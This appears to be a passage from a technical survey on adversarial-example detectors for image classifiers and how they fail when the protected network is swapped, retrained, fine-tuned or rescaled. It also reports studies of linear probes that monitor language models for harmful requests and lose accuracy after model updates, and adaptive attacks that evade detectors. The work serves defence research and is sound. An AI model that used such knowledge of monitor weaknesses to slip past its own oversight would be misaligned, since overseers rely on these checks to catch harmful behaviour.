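The proof also requires a measure of distance in which two steps of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. L2 and L∞ distances have this property, but the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of pixels in one continuous altered area, does not. The theorem therefore leaves open whether patches are easier to detect than to classify correctly.

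## What the detectors assume about the protected model

Both 2017 detectors assume that the network they measure at test time is the one the operator fitted them to. Feinman and colleagues always met this assumption because they fitted a new detector to each of their three networks. An operator who updates the network without refitting the detector violates the assumption.

After such an update, the density detector computes

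K(x) = (1 / |Xₜ|) · Σ exp( −‖φ_new(x) − φ_old(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

where φ_new(x) is the feature vector that the updated network gives the input and φ_old(xᵢ) is the stored feature vector of a training image. The subtraction makes sense only if both networks would give the same image roughly the same features.

### What the operator has fitted

The combined detector depends on the network through more than its reference features:

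| Fitted quantity | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Reference features | The network's last hidden layer, for every training image |
| Bandwidth | The spacing of those reference features |
| Mean and standard deviation of each score | The scores of benign and adversarial training images |
| Weights a, b and c of the logistic regression | The same scores, with adversarial images made to fool this network |
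| Threshold | The probabilities that the regression produces |
| Places and rate of dropout | The network's design (in 2017, half the units in the final layers) |

If the network changes, only the training images and their labels are sure to stay valid. Even the adversarial images used to train the regression may be out of date, because images that fooled the old network don't always fool the new one.

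### Swapping two hidden units

The density detector can break even when the classifier's outputs stay the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys ways to change a network's weights without changing what it computes, such as swapping two hidden units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights.

In the earlier example with two features, the normal input has features (4, 0.5). Suppose the logit of its predicted class is twice the first feature plus the second, or 2 × 4 + 0.5 = 8.5. The swap changes the features to (0.5, 4) and also exchanges their outgoing weights, so the logit is still 0.5 + 2 × 4 = 8.5. The swap leaves every other logit unchanged too, for every input.

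The old reference features are still (4, 0), (5, 0) and (4, 1). The normal input's squared distances to them rise from 0.25, 1.25 and 0.25 to 28.25, 36.25 and 21.25, so its density score falls from 0.767 to about 0.000008. The swap doesn't change the adversarial input's features, (2, 2), so its score stays at 0.034.

The detector now flags both inputs, and it rates the adversarial one as about 4,000 times more typical than the normal one. Lowering the threshold can't fix this, since any threshold that lets the normal input through also lets the adversarial one through.

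Old reference features can also cause the detector to miss an attack. Suppose another adversarial input of the same predicted class had features (0.5, 4) and a score of 0.000008 before the swap. After the swap, its features are (4, 0.5) and its score is 0.767.

Passing the training images through the altered network fixes the problem. Their features become (0, 4), (0, 5) and (1, 4), the distances return to their old values, and the normal input scores 0.767 again.

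### Scaling the features

Recomputing the reference features is not always enough. In a network that replaces negative activations with zero, an operator can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives this rule for a single unit. The rescaling multiplies the unit's activation by that number but leaves its contribution to each logit unchanged, so all the predictions stay the same.

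Suppose both features in the original example become four times as large, and the operator recomputes the reference features. Every squared distance is then 16 times as large. With σ² still at 2, the normal input scores about 0.09, which is below the threshold of 0.2, so the detector raises a false alarm. The adversarial input still scores lower, at practically zero, but the threshold no longer separates the two inputs.

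If the features instead become four times smaller, the normal input scores 0.98 and the adversarial one 0.77. Both pass, so the detector no longer protects the classifier from the adversarial input.

Multiplying all the features by some number affects the score in the same way as dividing the bandwidth by that number. A bandwidth chosen before the model changed can therefore do as much harm as a badly chosen one, and can even reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with training images at 0 and 4, shrinking the features by a factor of four would give the empty midpoint a higher score than the training images.

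Neither change affects the dropout detector. Dropping a unit removes its contribution to the logits, and neither swapping nor scaling alters that contribution. The thinned networks therefore make the same predictions as before, so the uncertainty score stays the same.

### Three degrees of staleness

How far out of date a detector is depends on what the operator recomputes after a change:

- **Old references.** The operator recomputes nothing. The detector compares features from two different networks, and even its ranking of inputs may be meaningless.
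- **New references with old settings.** The operator recomputes the reference features but keeps the bandwidth, the standardisation constants, the regression weights and the threshold. The detector compares like with like again, but may misjudge how much distance is suspicious.
- **Full refit.** The operator recomputes everything, including the adversarial images used to train the regression. Nothing is out of date.

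The worked example shows the effect of each on the density detector:

| Change to the network | What the operator recomputes | Normal input | Adversarial input | Result at a threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.767 | 0.034 | Correct |
| Units swapped | Nothing | 0.000008 | 0.034 | Flags both, ranking reversed |
| Units swapped | References | 0.767 | 0.034 | Correct |
| Features four times larger | References | 0.09 | almost 0 | Flags both |
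| Features four times smaller | References | 0.98 | 0.77 | Passes both |
| Either scaling | References and bandwidth | 0.767 | 0.034 | Correct |

In the last row, the bandwidth changes by the same factor as the features. Cross-validation would make this change automatically, because it fits the bandwidth to the spacing of the reference features.

The combined detector has more settings that can go out of date. In the earlier example of its logistic regression, log density had a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 5, and an average image got a 27% probability of being adversarial. Suppose the features grow by half and the operator recomputes only the reference features. Squared distances become 2.25 times as large, so the average image's log density falls to −22.5 if all the reference features are equally far from it. With the old mean and standard deviation, its standardised value is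 −2.5, which raises the probability to 82%, so the detector would reject an ordinary image.

Fully refitting a detector after the model changes brings it up to date, but doesn't guarantee good detection. The kernel-density detector did poorly on some deep networks even when researchers had fitted it to those networks.

### A new architecture

Replacing the backbone often changes the number of features. The released code takes 512 features from its CIFAR-10 network, while a ResNet-50 normally has 2,048 in its last hidden layer. The detector can't subtract vectors of different lengths, so the program stops with an error. This is the safest failure because the operator notices it at once.

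A ResNet-18 is more dangerous because it normally has 512 features too, so the program would run and return a score for every image even though the features come from an unrelated network.

Padding the feature vectors to the same length doesn't help either. In *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) padded the shorter vectors with zeros and tested image search after an upgrade from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50. They counted the networks as compatible if searching the old network's features with the new network's features worked better than using the old network for both. Ordinary hidden features failed this test on both CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

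### Retraining

Retraining keeps the architecture, so the feature vectors have the same length. But it starts from new random weights, and nothing makes a unit likely to take on the role that the unit in the same position had before. A layer of 128 units can be ordered in about 4 × 10²¹⁵ ways, and training doesn't favor any of them.

Retrained networks also differ in ways that reordering their units can't undo. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks with the same architecture on ImageNet from different random starting points. They recorded each unit's activations over the validation images and looked for the most strongly correlated unit in another network. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 92% in the fourth layer and was 75% in the fifth. These layers come before the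 one the density detector uses, so the figures can't be applied directly to that layer.

Li and colleagues also found that groups of units in different networks covered similar sets of directions, even where single units did not match. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that small language models trained from two random starting points learn the same features up to a rotation. A rotation does not change the distances between images in feature space. If retraining only rotated the features, recomputing the references would fully restore the density scores, but the old references would be useless.

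Researchers disagree about how similar separately trained networks are. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites work that found similar representations across random starting points, layer widths and architectures, but adds that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure of similarity. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) found convolutional layers less similar than generally expected, but left open whether its measure was the right one.

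The density detector uses the straight-line distance between raw feature vectors, without first reordering, rotating or rescaling them. Two networks can therefore be similar by a measure that allows for those changes and still be incompatible when used with this detector.

The old bandwidth may still work better after retraining than the old references do. Li and colleagues found that the average activations of units had almost the same distribution in each of their networks, which suggests that the scale of the features stays about the same. But the right bandwidth depends on the distances between images of the same class, which average activations don't determine. A change in the training procedure could also change the scale.

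### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so most units should keep their roles at first. As training continues, the features drift and the old reference features gradually become less accurate.

Even a small drift in each feature can greatly reduce the density, because the drift adds up over hundreds of features. With the released code's CIFAR-10 bandwidth, σ² is about 0.135. Suppose each of an input's 512 features moves by 0.02, and the overall shift is at right angles to the input's existing differences from the reference features. This adds 0.205 to each squared distance and divides the density by about 4.5. A drift of 0.05 per feature divides it by about 13,000.

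If every input drifts by the same amount in the same direction, as in this calculation, all the scores fall by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same and only the threshold is wrong. If different images drift in different directions, the ranking also gets worse.

If an operator freezes every layer up to and including the last hidden one and trains only the final weights, each image's features stay exactly the same and the reference features remain valid. Dropout uncertainty can still change, because it depends on the final weights.

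*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested how strongly training order affects a network's features. The two small networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same sequence.

In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, with accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their features still differed. Mutlu compared the features using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two sets of features match perfectly. Averaged over the last hidden layer and the layer before it, CKA fell short of 1 by 0.139. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the shortfall was 0.190 after 50,000 steps of shared training, so the extra training had not made the features match.

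CKA ignores rotations, reorderings and changes in overall scale, all of which can disrupt the density detector. The shortfall therefore leaves out some of the mismatch the detector would face. However, learning half of the digits at a time disturbs a network more than most fine-tuning does, and the experiment compared two networks with different training histories rather than one network before and after an update.

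### Removing dropout

Ordinary predictions don't use dropout, so someone deploying a network may see no reason to keep its dropout layers. But removing them fixes the uncertainty score at zero.

Without dropout, the combined detector still runs, but only density affects its output. In the earlier example, uncertainty had a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so every input's uncertainty score of zero becomes a standardised value of −0.5. For an adversarial image with average density and an uncertainty of 0.10 under dropout, the regression's probability that the image is adversarial falls from 73% to 18% when dropout is absent, the same as for any other image of average density.

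Changing the dropout rate has a milder effect. Most software scales up the outputs of the remaining units to compensate for the dropped ones. With this scaling, the variance of a unit's contribution to a logit is proportional to p / (1 − p), where p is the dropout rate. Lowering the rate in the last hidden layer from 0.5 to 0.2, with the same weights, cuts this variance to a quarter. The uncertainty score falls by about the same factor when the variation is small, so a threshold of 0.02 would need to fall to about 0.005. Moving dropout to other layers also changes the score, because the repeated passes vary different parts of the computation.

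### The same problem in image search

Image-search systems depend on stored features in much the same way. They keep a feature vector for every picture in a collection, called the gallery, and compare each new query with those vectors. When engineers upgrade the network, they normally have to recompute every vector in the gallery, which they call backfilling.

Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, measured what happens without backfilling. They independently trained two face-recognition networks, one on half of the people in a dataset and one on all of them, each producing 128 features. One test was to decide whether two sets of images showed the same person, and the other was to search a gallery for a match. Both tests were scored by the share of true matches found at a fixed, low rate of false matches.

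| Networks compared | Same person or not | Gallery search |
|---|---|---|
| Old with old | 77.86% | 59.34% |
| New with new | 86.96% | 76.88% |
| New with old | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Mixing features from the two networks produced no matches, even though the new network was better than the old one. Mixing doesn't always fail completely. On a pedestrian-recognition dataset, Shen and colleagues reported an average precision of 26.7% for mixed features, compared with 42.9% for the old network alone.

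Ricci and colleagues found the same failure over many updates. They trained 50 networks from scratch on CIFAR-100, each covering two more classes than the one before, and searched each network's features using its own features and those of every later network. Ordinary hidden features had an average accuracy of 2.29% over the 1,275 comparisons. Excluding the 50 in which a network searched its own features, the average is at most 2.4%, while random guessing would give about 1%.

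Logits, rescaled to a common length and adjusted for the added classes, averaged 22.68% over the same comparisons. They hold up better because the class labels fix their order, so the "cat" output must still stand for cats after retraining, while a hidden unit can take on any role. These experiments tested search, not detection, but a density detector that used logits, as in the formula given by Wiyatno and colleagues, might therefore lose less after retraining, though its bandwidth could still be wrong.

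Other research on search systems starts from the same incompatibility. *FastFill* (2023) and *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025) both describe recomputing the gallery as the standard remedy when engineers train the new network independently. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, says the same of databases of text and image features. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, point out that reusing old features only postpones the work, since engineers can't retire the old collection until they have recomputed every item.

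The density detector can break when only the scale of the features changes, because it compares a score with a fixed threshold. A search system, by contrast, only has to rank the right pictures first, and Ricci and colleagues ranked them by the angle between feature vectors, which stays the same if all the features grow by the same factor.

### Why accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

An operator who updates a classifier will usually check its accuracy, but that check can't show whether the detector is stale, because the network's final weights change along with its features. In the swapping example, the outgoing weights were swapped along with the units, so the logits stayed the same, but the stored reference features kept their old order.

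Trained networks can have similar accuracy but different features. The four networks trained by Li and colleagues had accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%, even though they had units that did not match across networks. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with different starting points and learning rates. The networks' features fell into distinct clusters by learning rate, although all the networks had similar training loss and many had similar test accuracy.

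Two networks with equal accuracy can make different predictions. In the matched pairs Mutlu studied, the networks disagreed on about 3% of test images. These disagreements also affect the density detector, which uses the predicted class to choose its reference features.

Mutlu also trained new linear classifiers on the frozen features of each pair. With 500 labelled examples per digit, their accuracies differed by only 0.09 percentage points on average. Both sets of features contained nearly the same information about the digits, arranged differently. A detector that still uses old reference features can't adapt to a different arrangement the way a new classifier can.

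The false positive rate on benign images is a better warning sign, but it can also mislead. It would rise sharply after the swap in the worked example. When the features shrank by a factor of four, however, both the normal and the adversarial input passed with higher scores than before, so an operator watching only for false alarms would think the detector had improved. To find out whether the detector still works, the operator has to test it on adversarial images made for the updated network.

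## The same architecture with different weights

The density detector can work much better on one network than on another with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy, even when an operator fits a new detector to each. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) kept the architecture and detection method the same and changed only the training loss. On CIFAR-10, this raised the detector's ROC-AUC against confident Carlini–Wagner attacks from 75.4% to 91.8%.

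### Reverse cross-entropy

Most classifiers are trained with the cross-entropy loss, −log F(x)ᵧ, where F(x)ᵧ is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. This loss doesn't directly control how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes. For example, a picture of a cat might get 0.90 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and almost nothing for "truck".

Pang and colleagues wanted the wrong classes to share the remainder equally. They trained with reverse cross-entropy (RCE),

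−(1 / (K − 1)) · Σ log F(x)ᵢ

where K is the number of classes and the sum runs over the K − 1 wrong ones. Minimising it produces a reverse classifier, which gives the correct class as little probability as possible and the wrong classes equal shares. After training, they flip the sign of every logit before the softmax function, and the correct class comes out on top.

For example, suppose a reverse classifier with ten classes gives the correct class a logit of −6 and each wrong class a logit of 0. The correct class then has a probability of 0.0003 and each wrong class 0.111. After the flip, the correct class has a logit of 6 and a probability of 0.978, while each wrong class has a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.0024.

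Pang and colleagues proved two bounds on the flipped outputs. Let α be the largest error in the reverse classifier's probabilities, measured from 0 for the correct class and 1/(K − 1) for each wrong class, and suppose α is much smaller than 1/K. After the flip:

- every probability is within α(K − 1)² of its proper target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others;
- any two wrong-class probabilities differ by at most 2α²(K − 1)².

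In the example, α is about 0.000275, so the first bound is 0.0223. The actual error is 0.0218. Halving α halves the first bound but quarters the second, so the wrong-class probabilities become equal faster than the classifier becomes accurate. With ordinary cross-entropy, the bound on the differences between those probabilities shrinks only in proportion to α.

The factor (K − 1)² grows from 81 for ten classes to almost a million for 1,000, so the theorem's guarantee is weak for a large classification task unless the training error is tiny.

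### Why equal wrong classes help

If the wrong classes have equal probabilities, they also have equal logits. With ten classes, setting the nine wrong logits equal gives eight linear equations that the features must satisfy. Normal images then gather near a lower-dimensional set inside their class's region.

Suppose a network has two features, u and v, and three classes A, B and C with logits u, v and −v. The logits of B and C are equal only on the line v = 0, so RCE moves normal images of class A towards that line. An attacker who starts at (4, 0) and must keep those two logits equal can move only along the line, and reaches the edge of class A at (0, 0), where each class has probability 1/3. An attacker who starts at (4, 3) and keeps v at 3 reaches the edge at (3, 3), where A and B each have probability almost 1/2.

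Pang and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If an attack starts from a point with equal wrong-class logits, the model's confidence at the boundary is 1/K, the lowest possible value, which would itself look suspicious.

The proof assumes a detector that stops the attacker from changing how the wrong classes share their probability. The density detector instead measures distance to the training images, so the theorem applies to it only loosely. The eight equations would also remove only eight of the 64 dimensions that a ResNet-32's last hidden layer normally has. The case for RCE therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

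### Density scores under the two losses

Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 with each loss, using the same training settings. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified 7.13% of test images with cross-entropy and 7.02% with RCE. On MNIST, the error rates were 0.38% and 0.29%. The density detector had these ROC-AUCs against oblivious attacks:

| Attack | MNIST: cross-entropy | MNIST: RCE | CIFAR-10: cross-entropy | CIFAR-10: RCE |
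|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| BIM | 90.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| BIM towards the least likely class | 96.2% | 98.6% | 84.2% | 93.9% |
| JSMA | 97.7% | 99.0% | 85.8% | 95.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.4% | 99.8% | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 91.1% | 99.6% | 75.4% | 91.8% |

RCE helped most where the ordinary network left the most room for improvement. It made detection slightly worse only for FGSM on CIFAR-10.

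Pang and colleagues changed the bandwidth along with the loss, using a σ² of about 3.85 for the ordinary network and 0.385 for the RCE network. Refitting the detector to each network was proper, but it means the table can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the bandwidth. A second measurement, which doesn't use a bandwidth, supports the explanation based on training. When they used only the evenness of the wrong-class probabilities as the detection score, the ROC-AUC against JSMA on CIFAR-10 rose from 27.3% for the ordinary network to 91.9% for the RCE network.

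RCE also changed how the detector treated random noise. In the ordinary network, noisy images had quite different densities from normal ones, and the detector couldn't tell the noisy images from JSMA or high-confidence Carlini–Wagner images. In the RCE network, noisy images had densities like those of normal images, so an operator who counts noisy images as benign would see fewer false alarms.

The ordinary network's 95.3% also suggests that a ResNet architecture alone doesn't explain why the kernel-density detector failed on CIFAR-10 in Carlini and Wagner's tests. Differences in training may have contributed.

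### Adaptive attacks on both networks

Pang and colleagues then ran Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack, which penalises an image until its density reaches the median for the training set. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change in pixel values, on a 0–255 scale.

| Dataset and loss | Attack images still below the median density | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 1% | 17.12 |
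| MNIST, RCE | 77% | 31.59 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 0% | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-10, RCE | 12% | 3.89 |

RCE made the attack harder on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 88% of the images still reached a normal density. Pang and colleagues argue that the images made against RCE no longer count as adversarial examples because their noise is plainly visible. That argument is easier to accept for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, where Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout uncertainty changed images by about five levels and they still looked unaltered to people.

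In a further test, the attack also had to make the network confident in the wrong label, with a margin κ of 5. None of the resulting images reached the median density under either loss. The search may have been too weak, since the attack also failed on the ordinary network, where it had always succeeded without the margin. It may also be hard to reach the median density while making the network confident in the wrong label.

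Adversarial images made without access to the protected network were harder to detect when the attacker's own network was trained with the same loss. Pang and colleagues made adaptive images on a ResNet-32 and tested them on a ResNet-56 with its own density detector. On CIFAR-10, the detector's ROC-AUC was 75.0% when both networks used cross-entropy and 84.9% when both used reverse cross-entropy. When the losses differed, it was 89.1% or 90.8%, depending on which network used which loss. Fewer than 15% of the images fooled the ResNet-56.

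### Training a network to be uncertain about altered images

Training can strengthen an uncertainty score too, as Deng, Yang and colleagues showed in *LiBRe* (2021). They start from a trained network and make 20 copies of its last few layers, except the output layer, while the earlier layers remain shared. The copies start out identical but gradually become different during fine-tuning, because each training image goes to one randomly chosen copy.

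A second part of the training objective encourages the copies to produce different features for altered images. Training adds uniform random noise to each image, passes the result through two of the copies, and rewards the distance between their features up to a cap. This requires no adversarial examples. At test time, the detector runs an input through all 20 copies and measures the variance of the features. The formula is almost the same as the one Feinman and colleagues used for dropout uncertainty, but with features instead of class probabilities.

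Deng and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ten oblivious attacks, most of which could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. The table shows the ROC-AUC for four of the attacks and the lowest across all ten. DIM is an iterative attack that randomly transforms the image as it searches.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DIM | Lowest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 63.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
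| LID | 84.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| MC dropout (variance of features) | 60.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 62.8% | 57.7% |
| LiBRe | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

The density and LID detectors had an advantage in this comparison because Deng and colleagues trained a separate version of each on every attack. LiBRe did slightly worse than the density detector on several attacks but had no bad failures. Fine-tuning didn't reduce the network's accuracy, which was 76.13% before and 76.19% after.

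LiBRe's extra copies make it a somewhat different network, so its results don't isolate the effect of training. Deng and colleagues came closer to isolating it with another experiment in the same paper, where they trained a different lightweight Bayesian network with and without the part of the objective that uses noisy images. Without that part, the ROC-AUC was 2.9% against FGSM and 2.1% against DIM, so the network was almost always more certain about an attacked image than about a normal one. Including it raised the figures to 99.0% and 98.9%.

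The choice of score mattered as much. When Deng and colleagues used the variance of class probabilities, as the 2017 detector did, MC dropout's ROC-AUC fell from 98.0% to 1.3% against the Carlini–Wagner attack and from 100.0% to 4.9% against PGD. The dropout row in the table therefore overstates how well the 2017 detector would perform.

LiBRe has two untested weaknesses. All the attacks targeted only the classifier, but an adaptive attacker could add feature variance to the attack objective. The training also raises the network's uncertainty on random noise, so the detector would probably reject many of the noisy images that Feinman and colleagues counted as benign.

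### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training also changes the weights without changing the architecture, and the density detector does poorly on the resulting networks. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retuned the detector for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Under PGD attacks of up to 8/255, its ROC-AUC was 58.8%, compared with 66.0% for LID and 76.8% for the network's confidence.

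An adversarially trained network classifies many attacked images correctly, so these figures, unlike the earlier ones, measure how well each score separates wrong predictions from right ones. The low figure for density shows that it is a poor guide to which predictions an operator should reject, but not how well it would separate attacked images from natural ones.

Adversarial training seems to help a different kind of detector. *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2019) fine-tuned a classifier for a few passes through the training data, with FGSM images making up half of each batch. Detection improved, especially for FGSM. The paper recomputed every attack on the fine-tuned network, so the attacked images changed along with the weights.

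### Keeping the old detector after an update

RCE and LiBRe show that training affects detection even when researchers refit the detector. If an operator skips the refit, the detector also relies on reference features and settings from the old weights. There appears to be no published test that keeps either 2017 detector unchanged while the network is fine-tuned, adversarially trained, pruned (some weights removed) or quantised (weights stored with fewer bits). Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a detector without adapting it, but they replaced the backbone, so the architecture changed too.

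Studies of language models provide indirect evidence. Developers often monitor these models with linear probes, which take a fixed weighted sum of the activations to recognise, for example, a harmful request. Like the density detector, a probe relies on one network's activations and can become inaccurate when that network changes.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models, froze the probes, and tested them again after 12 kinds of update to the models. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices, and QLoRA does the same on a quantised model.

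| Update | Median change in ROC-AUC | Probes that lost at least 5 points | Probes that fell below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.2 to −0.6 points | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −3.7 points | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −3.8 points | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −5.7 points | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to keep a model's outputs the same, and it left most probes intact. Probes lost performance after fine-tuning, but the information they relied on usually survived. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

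ROC-AUC could understate how much detection worsened. For probes that recognised high-stakes requests, median ROC-AUC fell by only 1.4 points, but the share of such requests they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.7 points.

Other probes have survived fine-tuning well. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one trained on a stronger model's reasoning and the other the developer's chat model. The direction that separates unsafe from safe requests rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' ROC-AUC on the main test changed by only −1.1 to +2.7 points.

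The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained on a collection of prompts called XSTest. Duan's most stable probes were also trained on XSTest, and only 7.9% of them lost five points or more. Duan's probes for personal information were the most fragile, with 57.1% losing that much. The effect of an update evidently depends on what the detector looks for as well as on how the weights changed.

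A stable ROC-AUC doesn't guarantee a stable threshold either. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. On the models that had learned from a stronger model, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%.

### Why probes may survive better than density

A linear probe measures a network's activations along only one direction, as Tsatsos points out, so they can shift a long way in other directions without changing its score. The density detector instead uses straight-line distance, which depends on movement in every direction.

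In the earlier example with two features, if all new features are rotated clockwise by 30° and the old reference features are kept, the normal input moves from (4, 0.5) to about (3.71, −1.57), and the adversarial one from (2, 2) to about (2.73, 0.73). A probe that flags any input whose first feature is below 3 still classifies both correctly. But the density score of the normal input falls from 0.77 to 0.15, while that of the adversarial input rises from 0.03 to 0.28. With the threshold at 0.2, the density detector now rejects the normal input and accepts the adversarial one.

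The density detector's use of the last hidden layer may add to the problem. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes from base language models after the models were trained further. The probes still worked almost as well on activations at the positions of the text, but only partly at the position where the model forms its answer. If image classifiers behave similarly, the last hidden layer, just before the answer, would be among the layers that fine-tuning disturbs most, but nobody has shown this.

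Even the good results for probes under quantisation may not apply to kernel-density detection. Small shifts add up over hundreds of features, so rounding errors that a probe tolerates could still push a density score across its threshold. The probe studies are even weaker evidence about dropout uncertainty, which stores no features and depends on how predictions vary under dropout.

### Old attacks on new weights

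Changing the weights also changes which inputs are adversarial. In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Song, Yan and Tan made Carlini–Wagner images that always fooled one network, then trained a new network with the same architecture. The old images fooled the new network 6.72% of the time on MNIST, 17.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.17% on a German traffic sign dataset.

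The 17.3% figure for CIFAR-10 probably overstates how well the attack transferred, because it counts any wrong label, and some of those may be ordinary mistakes. The original network already misclassified about 20% of unaltered validation images.

If an operator refitted the combined detector's logistic regression using 1,000 stored CIFAR-10 attacks, the new network would classify roughly 830 of them correctly. The regression would learn to reject inputs that no longer fool the network.

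Song and colleagues used this weakness of old attacks as a defence. Their system makes several new networks by randomly changing the original network's weights and retraining it. Retraining took 11 to 18 epochs per network, compared with 22 to 44 from scratch. The system flags an input when too many of the new networks disagree about its label. In an experiment with 20 independently trained networks, the networks gave at least two different labels to 51% of the old adversarial images. For nearly all the others, every network gave the correct label.

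The protection weakens as the attacker allows more distortion, because strongly altered images transfer more often. It also depends on keeping the new weights secret. Shan, Ding and colleagues warn in *Post-breach Recovery* (2022) that even networks trained on different data often share adversarial examples, so retraining a leaked model may not be enough.

Neo, a system by Shan and colleagues, makes successive versions of a network differ by adding hidden, artificially generated data to the training set of each. When a version leaks, the operator replaces it and adds a filter that compares each input's loss on the leaked version with its loss on the new one, because an attack made for the leaked version fits that version unusually well. In their tests, Neo withstood 7 to 10 successive leaks, and adaptive attacks typically reduced that number by less than one.

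## A detector moved to a different network

An operator who replaces the backbone can keep the old detector unchanged, adapt it to the new network, or train a new one. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared all three options under adaptive attacks. The average ROC-AUC was 29.9% for an unchanged detector, 87.7% for an adapted one and 84.0% for a new one. Reusing the detector unchanged clearly failed, but the attacks and the test set-up made its score lower than the change of network alone would have.

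The detector in their system, GraphRectify, is a small neural network that learns to recognise adversarial images from the activations of the classifier it protects. It doesn't use density or dropout.

### Four layers as a small graph

The detector takes measurements at four points in the classifier, from early to late. Each layer of a convolutional network outputs a stack of grids called channels, and the detector reduces each channel to one number. In a ResNet-18 this normally gives four lists, of 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers. A trained layer called a projection then turns each list into 128 numbers, and the four resulting lists are the nodes of the graph.

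To connect the nodes, the detector computes the cosine similarity of each pair and replaces negative values with zero. It then adds 1 to each node's similarity with itself and divides each row of similarities by its total. For example, if the first node has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself and 0.5, 0 and −0.3 with the others, its row becomes 2, 0.5, 0 and 0. Dividing by the total, 2.5, gives 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0.

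The detector then updates every node twice with the rule

h′ᵢ = ψ( W₁hᵢ + W₂ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼhⱼ )

where hᵢ is a node, Aᵢⱼ are the similarities, W₁ and W₂ are trained weights and ψ is a non-linear function. In the example, the sum for the first node mixes 80% of that node with 20% of the second.

A final two-layer network outputs a probability that the image is adversarial. Its input is 273 numbers: a weighted average of the nodes (128), the largest value in each position (128), the similarities (16), and a measure of how much connected nodes differ (1). Vashagh and Razavi-Far propose that an attack disturbs the relations between layers, and that a detector can reuse what it has learned about those relations on another network.

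### The old network as a guide

The new network's projections have to produce nodes that the old graph detector can interpret. GraphRectify helps them with a correction:

corrected node = v_new + 0.1 · tanh( R(v_new, v_old) )

Here v_new is a node from the new network, v_old is the matching node that the old network produces for the same image, and R is a small trained network. Because tanh keeps every output between −1 and 1, each number in a node can move by at most 0.1. For example, if a number is 0.62 and R outputs 0.5 for it, the corrected value is 0.62 + 0.1 × tanh(0.5), or about 0.67.

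The correction can move a whole node by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.13. The projection's normalisation step initially gives each node a length of about 11.3, so the correction is limited to around a tenth of that length and the projections have to do most of the fitting.

During adaptation, the operator trains only the new projections and the correction networks, and the rest of the detector stays frozen. The old network must keep running beside the new one on every input, because the correction uses the old network's nodes. An operator who upgraded to save computation would lose much of that saving.

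### The experiments

Vashagh and Razavi-Far used CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. STL-10 has 13,000 labelled photographs, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. They changed the backbone from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, from ResNet-34 to ResNet-18, and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, a compact network from a different family. They fitted the detectors with 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 100% of the training images, but always trained the classifiers on the full training set. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

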